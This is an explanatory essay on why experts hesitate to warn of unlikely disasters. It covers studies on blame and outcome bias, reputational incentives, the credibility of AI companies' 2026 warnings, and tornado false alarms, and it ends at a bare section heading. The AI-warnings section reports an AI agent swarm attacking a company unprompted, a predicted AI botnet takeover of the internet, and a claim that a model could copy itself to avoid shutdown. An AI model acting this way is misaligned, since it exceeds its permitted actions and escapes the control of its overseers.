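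The warning was worth giving by almost any measure. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each one averted. Even so, people were less willing to give the warning under their own names. Those who had to warn in public still leaned towards doing so on average, since 4.56 is above the middle of the scale.

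People might prefer anonymity simply because they dislike publicity, so Caviola and colleagues tested whether the odds mattered. They asked 539 Americans to imagine warning of a storm. In one version 100 million people would die, but the probability was only 1%. In the other the toll was one million and the probability 99%, so the expected number of deaths was nearly the same. Participants could warn under their own names or give up a quarter of their monthly income to do it anonymously. They were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely (an average of 3.67, compared with 3.24 for the likely storm), and they also feared blame more (4.39 compared with 3.65). The 381 Chinese participants who took the same study in Mandarin were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or not.

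Two further studies involved people who might have to give such warnings in their work. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The threat was either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The policymakers preferred anonymity slightly more when the loss was unlikely (3.87) than when it was likely (4.14), on a scale from 1 to 5 where lower numbers evidently meant a stronger preference for anonymity.

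The other group was 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They imagined warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, the suffering of AI systems and catastrophes. One risk was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but only moderately severe. Both were equally important to prepare for. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one.

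In the storm, revenue and AI studies, the less likely danger was also the more severe one. Someone who warns of 100 million deaths may expect to be called alarmist because of the number, however likely the deaths are. The researchers could have varied only the probability, but then the unlikely danger would also have been less worth warning about. So the comparisons show that people are warier of raising unlikely disasters than likely, smaller ones, but not how much of this is due to the probability.

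All these answers were about imagined cases, in which nobody could lose a job or a grant. They don't show how many AI researchers have kept a real warning to themselves. The results also seem to have appeared only as a working paper, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

One of the ten studies, by Caviola and colleagues, looked more directly at blame. Judges and lawyers assessed a decision to warn, and they considered it less justifiable if the danger had not materialised than if it had. Their work often requires them to judge whether someone acted reasonably, so one might have hoped they would ignore the outcome. But calling a decision less justifiable is much milder than dismissing the person who made it.

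### Outcome bias

The judges and lawyers were showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known when it was made. The classic experiments are in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In one, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision was a physician's choice to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it.

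The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was a success. The students knew the 8% figure in both versions, so they learned nothing new from the death about the risk the physician had taken. Participants whom Baron and Hershey asked said they should not take outcomes into account, but they did so anyway.

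Twenty students are a small sample, and each saw both endings. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass cases with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect by the conventions of psychology. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though with a wide confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08.

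These figures don't measure how harshly people judge false alarms, because a patient's death is a very different outcome from a wasted vaccine. Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles are more relevant. Participants thought less of a choice when the rejected option would have ended well. Evacuating a town before a storm that then misses it is a choice of this kind, because staying at home would have been fine.

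Hindsight bias, a related error, can add to the blame. People who know what happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. If the predicted harm does not occur, they may believe that any sensible person would have expected that outcome, and that the warner was therefore careless.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Outsiders are often in this position when an AI company warns about a model they can't examine. How much they should learn from a year without the predicted harm depends on what the company claimed.

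Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be a careful forecaster, whose probabilities are correct, or an alarmist, whose warnings never come true. The warner announces a 5% chance of disaster this year, and nothing happens. A careful forecaster would see that result 95% of the time and an alarmist 100% of the time. The listener's confidence that the warner is careful should therefore fall from 50% to 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 49%. If the announced chance were 90%, it should fall to 0.10 ÷ 1.10, or about 9%. It is therefore unfair to lose as much confidence in the warner when nothing happens after a 5% warning as after a 90% warning.

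### Why advisers play safe

Even a fair audience can give an adviser a reason to keep quiet. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who receives private evidence about what will happen and reports to an evaluator. The evaluator later sees the outcome and uses it to judge how good the expert's information is. The expert cares only about that judgement.

Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that full honesty is almost never stable when experts want to look well informed. If the evaluator believes every report, the expert will choose the one they expect to be best for their reputation, which is usually not the honest one. In their main examples, experts move their reports towards what everyone expected beforehand, because an extreme prediction is too likely to look as if it was based on bad information.

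Their simplest case shows why this matters for rare dangers. Suppose the only possible states are danger and safety, and the expert's signal is right with probability a. If the evaluator trusts the reports, a correct one improves the expert's reputation and an incorrect one damages it, by amounts that are the same in either state. The expert will therefore report whichever state now looks more likely. If b is the danger's base rate, its probability after a danger signal is

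ba ÷ [ba + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

This reaches one half only if b is at least 1 − a, so the expert will report a danger signal honestly only if the danger's base rate is at least as high as the signal's error rate.

Suppose a danger has a base rate of 5% and an expert's signal is right 80% of the time. A danger signal then raises the probability of danger to about 17%. If the danger is a pandemic, the public would want to know that. But a warning would have an 83% chance of turning out wrong, so the expert reports safety. If the base rate were 1%, the signal would have to be right at least 99% of the time for an honest warning to be in the expert's interest.

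The expert in this example must say either "danger" or "safety". An expert who could say "17%" would do better under a proper scoring rule, which grades probabilities so that experts get their best score on average by giving their honest estimate.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who know how good they are may do this if the evaluator expects them to report their overall beliefs. Better experts tend to have more extreme beliefs, so sounding extreme can make an expert look better. They also note that experts competing for a single prize may have a reason to stand out. The same concern for reputation could lead a commentator to make a sensational prediction and a staff scientist to leave a 17% risk out of a report.

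Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory on 94 people in a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan. They used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The shell's colour always matched the core's in one urn and was unrelated to it in another. A reporter saw the shell of a ball from one of the urns and told an evaluator its colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

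Blue cores were more common than orange ones, so orange was the unlikely event. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but those who saw an orange shell could report either colour. Reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue, and this fell to 37% when 80% were blue, as the theory predicts. About 30% of the reporters mostly told the truth in both conditions, even though this earned them less money when 80% of the cores were blue.

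The evaluators' average estimates, in percent, show what the reporters stood to lose when 80% of the cores were blue.

| | Core was orange (unlikely) | Core was blue (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter said orange | 58.7 | 16.8 |
| Reporter said blue | 30.2 | 56.4 |

A reporter who raised a false alarm, by saying orange when the core was blue, received an estimate of 16.8, while one who missed an orange core received 30.2. Much of this gap comes from the rules of the game, so it does not by itself show that people punish false alarms more than misses. Reporters could not claim to have seen orange when they hadn't, so a wrong orange report proved that the ball came from the useless urn, and the correct estimate was zero. A wrong blue report was more ambiguous, because the reporter might have seen an orange shell and hidden it.

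Meloso and colleagues also replaced the human evaluators with computers programmed to treat every report as true. This raised honesty by 17 percentage points when 60% of the cores were blue, which gave the unlikely event a 40% chance, but made no measurable difference when 80% were blue, which gave it a 20% chance.

The problem may be worse among the most respected experts. In *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) model an expert who can give either risky advice, which may visibly fail, or safe advice, whose result reveals little. They assume, roughly, that a failure reveals more than a success about an expert who already has a high reputation. Under that assumption, experts with higher reputations need stronger evidence before they give risky advice. If warning is the risky advice, the scientists most trusted by the public will be the slowest to warn.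 However, silence is also risky if the disaster happens and people learn that the expert suspected it.

### Blame for staying silent

People also blame those who fail to prevent a disaster. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that how much people blamed others after a perceived terrorist attack was associated with how severe and upsetting the attack was, but largely not with how likely it had been. An official who reasonably ignored a remote threat may therefore be blamed about as much as one who ignored a probable threat.

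This can lead officials to warn too much. During a hurricane in 2011, officials told people in its projected path to take precautions. McGraw explained in WYSO's *To dodge blame officials prepare public for worst* (2011) that officials could avoid blame by presenting the worst possible case, because people are less upset when the reality falls short of it. People may complain about hype, but they would be outraged if an official told them it was safe to stay and the storm then destroyed their house.

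So fear of blame seems to make hurricane officials warn more and Caviola and colleagues' imaginary virus experts warn less. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let A be the blame for a false alarm and M the blame for staying silent before a disaster. Suppose that nobody blames a person who warned correctly, or one who stayed silent when nothing happened. If the probability of the disaster is p, someone who only wants to avoid blame will warn when

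pM > (1 − p)A, or equivalently M ÷ A > (1 − p) ÷ p.

Blame for staying silent also depends on whether anyone finds out. The last column below assumes that the public learns of one in ten experts who stay silent.

| Probability of the disaster | M ÷ A needed if silence always comes out | M ÷ A needed if it comes out one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 190 |
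| 1% | 99 | 990 |

A hurricane forecaster is near the top of the middle column because the storm is visibly approaching and everyone knows whose job it is to warn of it. A researcher with a private suspicion about an AI model is near the bottom of the last column. Even if the public would be 100 times angrier about silence before a catastrophe than about a false alarm, this researcher would be safer saying nothing.

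Staying silent before a disaster probably brings more blame than raising a false alarm, since people have died and their relatives want an explanation. But when a danger is unlikely, blame for a false alarm is much more probable. Neither McGraw's team nor Caviola's seems to have measured both kinds of blame on the same scale, so nobody can say how likely a danger must be before warning becomes the better way to avoid blame. Most people also have motives other than avoiding blame, which may be why participants in the virus study still leaned towards warning.

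The calculation may understate the blame warners face, because it assumes that those who turn out to be right escape it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. It argues that a physicist who objected publicly could expect blame for ruining the most exciting opportunity in a generation, whether the objection was right or wrong. This describes what physicists might plausibly fear and doesn't show that any of them kept quiet. But an AI researcher whose warning stopped a product launch could face similar blame, because colleagues would see the lost revenue but not any harm the warning prevented.

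### Making it easier to warn

Anonymity has the clearest measured effect. In the virus study, it raised willingness to warn by 0.69 points on the seven-point scale and reduced concern about blame by 1.22 points. Caviola and colleagues suggest that institutions could publish an expert's risk estimate, arguments, evidence, qualifications and type of employer, but keep the name secret.

The study may overstate how well anonymous warnings would work, because it promised participants that decision-makers would take even an anonymous warning seriously. In real life, readers could not check the warner's past record or financial interests. Anonymity would also let someone raise repeated false alarms without losing credibility. An institution would therefore need to know who the warner was and check the evidence before publishing it.

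Research on nurses gives some idea of what anonymity might do in a real workplace. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* examined why 232 nurses had not reported contact with patients' blood or other fluids. Of these, 44.8% strongly endorsed fear of being blamed or judged careless as a reason, and 58.6% wanted an anonymous or confidential way to report. But when asked for their most important reason, only 12.5% chose fear of blame, slightly fewer than the 13.8% who chose a long or complicated process. These nurses feared blame for an accident, not for a failed prediction. Still, a company that sets up an anonymous channel should also make it quick to use.

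Another remedy is to state the probability. In one of Caviola and colleagues' studies, participants considered someone who raised a false alarm more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had said how likely the danger was. People are also more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that includes a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But the probability has to reach the audience. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* predicts that media coverage will drop such nuances, so that people hear that disaster is certain and then remember that it never came. Something like this happened to OpenAI in 2019, when its "not sure" was reported as "too dangerous to release".

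People were also more willing to warn when they had objective evidence of the danger. If an astronomer points out an approaching asteroid that others can see, nobody can accuse the astronomer of having imagined it, even if it misses. Warnings about AI often depend on judgement and long chains of argument, which makes it harder for the person giving the warning to share responsibility for it. An AI warning is more like the asteroid warning when it is based on a capability test that outsiders can repeat.

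Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale danger if others had already done so, since they would not be the only ones blamed. In a computer simulation, they showed how this could start a cascade, in which the experts who think the danger most likely, or who mind criticism least, speak first and make it safer for the next most worried to join them. The researchers suggest that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made it easier for others to talk about the risks of AI, and that open letters with many signatures help for the same reason. But if people sign partly because others have, the signatures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

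An employer could instead reward people for warnings that come true. In Lukyanov and colleagues' model, a bonus paid only for success makes experts more willing to give risky advice. A bonus for warnings that come true would create a perverse incentive, because experts would get nothing if their warning led people to prevent the disaster.

Employers can also limit who can overrule a warning. *Big bang, low bar* recommends designing institutions so that people who dislike a message cannot easily dismiss the messenger. It gives the example of hospitals, where managers should not be able to override consultants on critical care.

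Finally, institutions could regularly ask experts about dangers, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning. Caviola and colleagues propose that experts list every risk they see, including unlikely and speculative ones, and assess each one. Experts answering a question should have less reason to fear looking alarmist. None of the ten studies tested this idea, but surveys of experts already do something similar. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025.

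Asking employees about risks may not be enough when an honest answer would embarrass a colleague or manager. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* describes a study of a classified workplace where employees under-reported suspicious behaviour by supervisors and coworkers, even though reporting was mandatory. Similarly, an AI company that questions its staff every month could fail to hear about dangers their own managers are responsible for.

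## Should a warning count for less when the company giving it may profit?

An AI company may gain from warning of a danger, while an employee who gives the same warning may lose their job. The warning can make the company's product sound powerful, draw attention away from harm that AI is already causing, or encourage governments to write rules that favour established companies. Readers therefore have good reason to discount a warning that rests only on the company's word, but much less reason to discount a test result or a proof that other people can check.

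### The September 2026 warnings

The argument about motives intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

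Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He pointed to a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that had attacked the start-up Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked machines) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access.

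Many critics saw such warnings as a sales pitch. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) used the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology, and said other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the press coverage. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin had dismissed an earlier Anthropic call for a pause, which the Irish Examiner reported under the title *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*.

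Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more careful case, because he accepted that Amodei was sincere. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The proposed rules would make every competitor do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. If they worked at Anthropic's offices and earned a fifth of what its staff did, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it.

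An older charge is that these warnings distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril's AlgorithmWatch article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, with AI companies, whose executives talk about future catastrophes. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, several executives called for a moratorium on new language models. Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was talking about existential risk and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

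That sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the retreat. He doesn't claim that the companies planned this, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message was working.

### Thirty years of predicted cyber catastrophe

In October, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of an AI catastrophe and preparing for a public revolt against their industry. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Much of the work was educating members of Congress, because the executives wanted to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, though OpenAI said its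 own scenarios were "not treated as inevitable".

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, accepts that planning with disaster scenarios is useful, but objects that companies use them as marketing aimed at Congress and that journalists then treat the worry of serious people as evidence of the threat. He had seen similar scenarios before. In the early 1990s RAND, a research organisation, developed a planning method called "the day after", named after a 1983 television film about nuclear war. One of its studies, published in 1996, imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Similar exercises followed, including Eligible Receiver and Cyber ShockWave. Thirty years after the study, the United States and Iran were at war, and Lawson noted that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

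Lawson's history is most useful as a rough base rate. If a cyber catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of going thirty years without one would be only about 4%. If the annual chance were 3%, it would be about 40%. The quiet decades are therefore strong evidence against the idea that catastrophe was always imminent, but they are compatible with a rare danger. Anyone who expects a catastrophe within a year needs to show what has changed. Tests of what new models can do are evidence of a change, but a rehearsal isn't, because its organisers decide beforehand that the disaster happens.

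The history is weaker evidence about commercial motives, because people with nothing to sell can also overestimate a danger. Some of the old scenarios were advertisements for security companies, but others came from RAND, a nonprofit. RAND also runs "day after" exercises about advanced AI. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes one about a robot insurgency.

### What a motive does to the evidence

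How much a profit motive should weaken a warning depends on how often the company would give the warning if there were no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A company that gains nothing from warnings would warn 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. Its warning should raise the listener's estimate to 47%. A company that profits from warnings might also warn 80% of the time about a dangerous model, but 60% of the time about a safe one. Its warning should raise the estimate only to 13%.

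Suppose an outside tester, who detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, examines the second company's model and finds the danger. The probability that the model is dangerous rises from 13% to 54%. The company's motive makes no difference to this update as long as the company cannot influence the tester. But the company can still influence which results people see. If it runs fifty tests and publishes only the most alarming result, it may mislead people about the model even if it reports that result accurately.

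Even if the company in this example always warned, whether or not the danger was real, its warning would leave the listener's estimate unchanged at 10%. A worthless warning is not evidence of safety, so a critic who shows that a company had a motive to warn has not shown that its product is harmless.

It is also unclear whether the profit motive encourages warnings or discourages them. Fortune (2026) reports a complaint that Amodei's warnings were feeding public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres and may be making business harder for AI companies. A company worried about this would have a reason to keep quiet. Companies may also say different things to different people. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but that by 2025 the company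 was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China.

Critics can judge a warning without deciding whether the company's possible profit should count against it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, said that Amodei's botnet prediction "is not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a practical obstacle (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company can cut off access to its commercial models, and attackers who use open models must pay for the computing.

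Other specialists at least partly agreed with Amodei. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do billions of dollars in damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. That would be a disaster, but far less serious than taking over the internet. Several people on both sides work for companies that sell security, so a reader who dismissed everyone with a commercial interest would miss most of the technical argument.

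The objection about regulation is also separate from whether the danger is real. Someone can believe the botnet is a real danger and still think Anthropic should have no part in writing the rules. Karpf would prefer the government to enforce tougher rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

### What holding back costs

A warning that costs the company money is better evidence of sincerity, but only if the cost would deter a company that didn't believe the warning. Suppose the publicity from withholding a model is worth $50 million. If withholding it costs $20 million in sales, even a company that doesn't believe the warning would profit from withholding it. If it costs $200 million, the company would need another reason worth at least $150 million, such as fear of the damage the model might do.

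Anthropic lost some business by restricting Mythos Preview, though how much is unclear. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that only some American agencies had access to the model, and that OpenAI was using the confusion to offer its competing GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign government offices. But the restriction also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and the company was selling a successor by June.

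Delaying a release can hurt a company commercially when competitors are close behind. Anthropic has announced a six-week delay of its latest frontier model to address security, according to a CyberScoop headline. Six weeks is about a third of the lead that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Outsiders would need figures to judge how much the company gave up.

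A company gives up much less when it calls for everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That design is sensible, since no company wants to be the only one to stop. But it also means that Altman and Elon Musk risked little by responding favourably, so their support is weak evidence of how worried they are.

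Even a large sacrifice shows only that the company believes its warning. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei believed his without one, and a sacrifice would not answer Ciaran Martin's questions about the botnet.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

Coxon gave up a job at a company where, according to Karpf, even entry-level positions are advertised at around $400,000 a year. Fortune counts the September episode as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of such companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It is hard to see how resigning in protest could be a marketing trick, though staff who stay may share their employer's interests.

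Coxon's technical claims still need checking. He told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's best models need specialised machines, in effect supercomputers, that exist almost entirely in data centres. Johnson quotes him as seeing "a zero chance" that such a model could extract itself and run in the wild.

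Some warnings predate the AI industry, so the people who gave them had no AI company to promote. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within a decade. More recently, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) reported in February that former officials and leading security experts agreed that a major AI-enabled cyberattack was coming.

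Officials have motives too, since a frightening threat can justify a bigger budget. But when people with different interests reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, marketing becomes a less likely explanation. If an official, a professor and a former employee are all relying on the same company's test results, their agreement adds no separate evidence.

### A claim that outsiders could check

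On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had produced the research. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that an AI company could break widely used encryption (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Anthropic claimed only to have found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and said the attack posed no real-world threat.

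The same day, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry published its own verdict, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The two standards use lattices built from structured blocks, and the attack exploits that structure. If n is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack takes about

n^(c log n)

steps, where c is a constant. This means that making the blocks bigger adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which also raises the exponent. Even against the weakest versions, the panel estimated, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and they too are far beyond practical reach.

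CIRG therefore concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. It expected researchers to improve the attack, but recommended that organisations keep moving to the new encryption, because a quantum computer could break the systems they use now with far fewer resources. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

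Anthropic's interest in publicity hardly mattered here, because cryptographers could check the mathematics themselves. They did so quickly, partly because Anthropic had given drafts to several panel members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They could not check in the same way Anthropic's statement that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, because how convincing that was depended on how thoroughly Anthropic had searched. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

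A second cryptography warning followed within a week. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had told the American government but would not publish their methods, so the public cannot check the claim. It does have some support. The companies are rivals, the government has called for a faster move to the new standards, and both companies are bringing forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

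Anthropic could publish the lattice attack because nobody can use it. A company that finds a usable attack cannot safely publish it, so it has to rely on a few outsiders who can keep a secret, such as government cryptographers. The public must then decide whether to trust those outsiders.

### What to ask about a company's warning

A reader can start by asking who else has tested the claim and who paid them. On 2 September the consulting firm Booz Allen confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break into a realistic company network without human help, according to OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks*. This supports Anthropic's claims about what its models can do, but Booz Allen also had something to promote, because it released its own "Cyber Weapon Index" with the result. A government test, such as the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview,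 is less open to this concern.

Asking what result would count against the warning also helps. Unlike Anthropic's April warning about Mythos, Amodei's botnet prediction has a time limit, which runs out in September 2027. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, and Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. A testable version might be that by September 2027 a swarm will be able to seize half the machines on a large, defended practice network and hold them for a week while defenders try to remove it. If the best available models failed that test, the prediction would be wrong. Amodei would also need to say how the date should change if companies slowed down as he asked.

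Finally, a reader can ask what the company gave up compared with what it would have done anyway. A company sacrifices very little by withholding a model it lacks the computing power to sell. It sacrifices more if it turns away paying customers while a competitor serves them, and it could publish an estimate of the lost sales. A promise that depends on everyone else agreeing requires no sacrifice until they do. Of the three steps Amodei proposed in September, only the one on outside evaluators bound Anthropic regardless of what its competitors or a government did.

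## Do false alarms make people ignore the next tornado warning?

People may discount a warning because the company giving it could profit, or because earlier warnings proved false. Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on the second reason. The US National Weather Service issues thousands of them a year and checks whether a tornado followed each one. About three in four have been false alarms.

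False alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to respond to the next warning. Tornadoes have killed more people in areas with more false alarms, but surveys disagree about whether people there are less likely to act on a warning. Cutting false alarms also means missing more tornadoes. Forecasters missed many more when they apparently began to demand more evidence before issuing warnings in 2012.

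### How forecasters issue and check a warning

The National Weather Service's 122 local offices issue tornado warnings when radar, spotters or other evidence suggests that a tornado is forming or already on the ground. A forecaster outlines the area the storm is likely to cross and sets the warning to expire, often after about 30 or 45 minutes. Broadcasters, sirens and phone alerts pass the warning on, and officials advise people to take shelter immediately.

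Afterwards, the service compares the warning with spotters' reports and surveys of storm damage. It counts the warning as a hit if a tornado touched down anywhere in the warned area while the warning was in force. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public when a warning was a false alarm.

The National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director, Graham (2026). Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, give its official targets as a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%, a detection rate of at least 72%, and average advance notice of at least 13 minutes. The service can therefore meet its false-alarm target even if seven in ten warnings are false. It did so in nine of the twelve years they examined, up to 2022, but it has missed its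 targets for detection and advance notice since 2011.

The false alarm ratio is high partly because most threatening storms do not produce a tornado. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia assume that a tornado occurs in 10% of the situations where forecasters consider a warning. They call this figure arbitrary, but think the true figure is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

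Suppose forecasters face 1,000 such situations, 100 of which produce a tornado. If they warn of 67 of the tornadoes and 75% of their warnings are false, they give 201 false alarms. They still correctly give no warning in 699 of the 900 harmless situations, or 78%.

Forecasters also have to warn before they can be sure. If they waited until a tornado was on the ground, they could avoid nearly all false alarms, but nobody would get advance notice.

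A warning issued after a tornado touches down can still have a positive lead time in the official statistics. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. People where it first struck had no notice. But the National Weather Service calculates lead time for each minute a tornado is on the ground and averages the results, so it recorded a lead time of 2.65 minutes.

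### Deaths where false alarms are common

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter tested whether American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed or injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. They adjusted for other factors, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning.

A local false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. If a tornado were expected to kill ten people in one area, a similar tornado would be expected to kill 11 to 13 in an area with a ratio that much higher. Simmons and Sutter found the effect with each of the several areas and periods they used to calculate the local ratio. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths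 by 4% to 11%.

Simmons and Sutter's finding is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But they had no record of whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it, so they inferred the cry-wolf effect from the pattern of casualties.

Differences between forecast offices could explain part of the pattern. Bewley and colleagues found that offices with similar numbers of tornadoes still differed widely in false alarms, detection and lead time. They could not identify why, but suggested that experience, training and staffing may play a role. An understaffed office might give more false alarms and also describe real dangers less clearly. People could then die because the warnings were poor, even if nobody had stopped believing them.

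On 27 April 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama. Almost 80% of warnings in the Birmingham area had been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a television meteorologist there who had urged viewers to take shelter that day, was certain that the high ratio of false alarms "killed people". The following month a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, and the Weather Service concluded that many residents had become "desensitized or complacent" because they thought the sirens went off so often. These are informed judgements about particular disasters, but nobody can know how many people would have taken shelter if there had been fewer false alarms.

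### What people say they do

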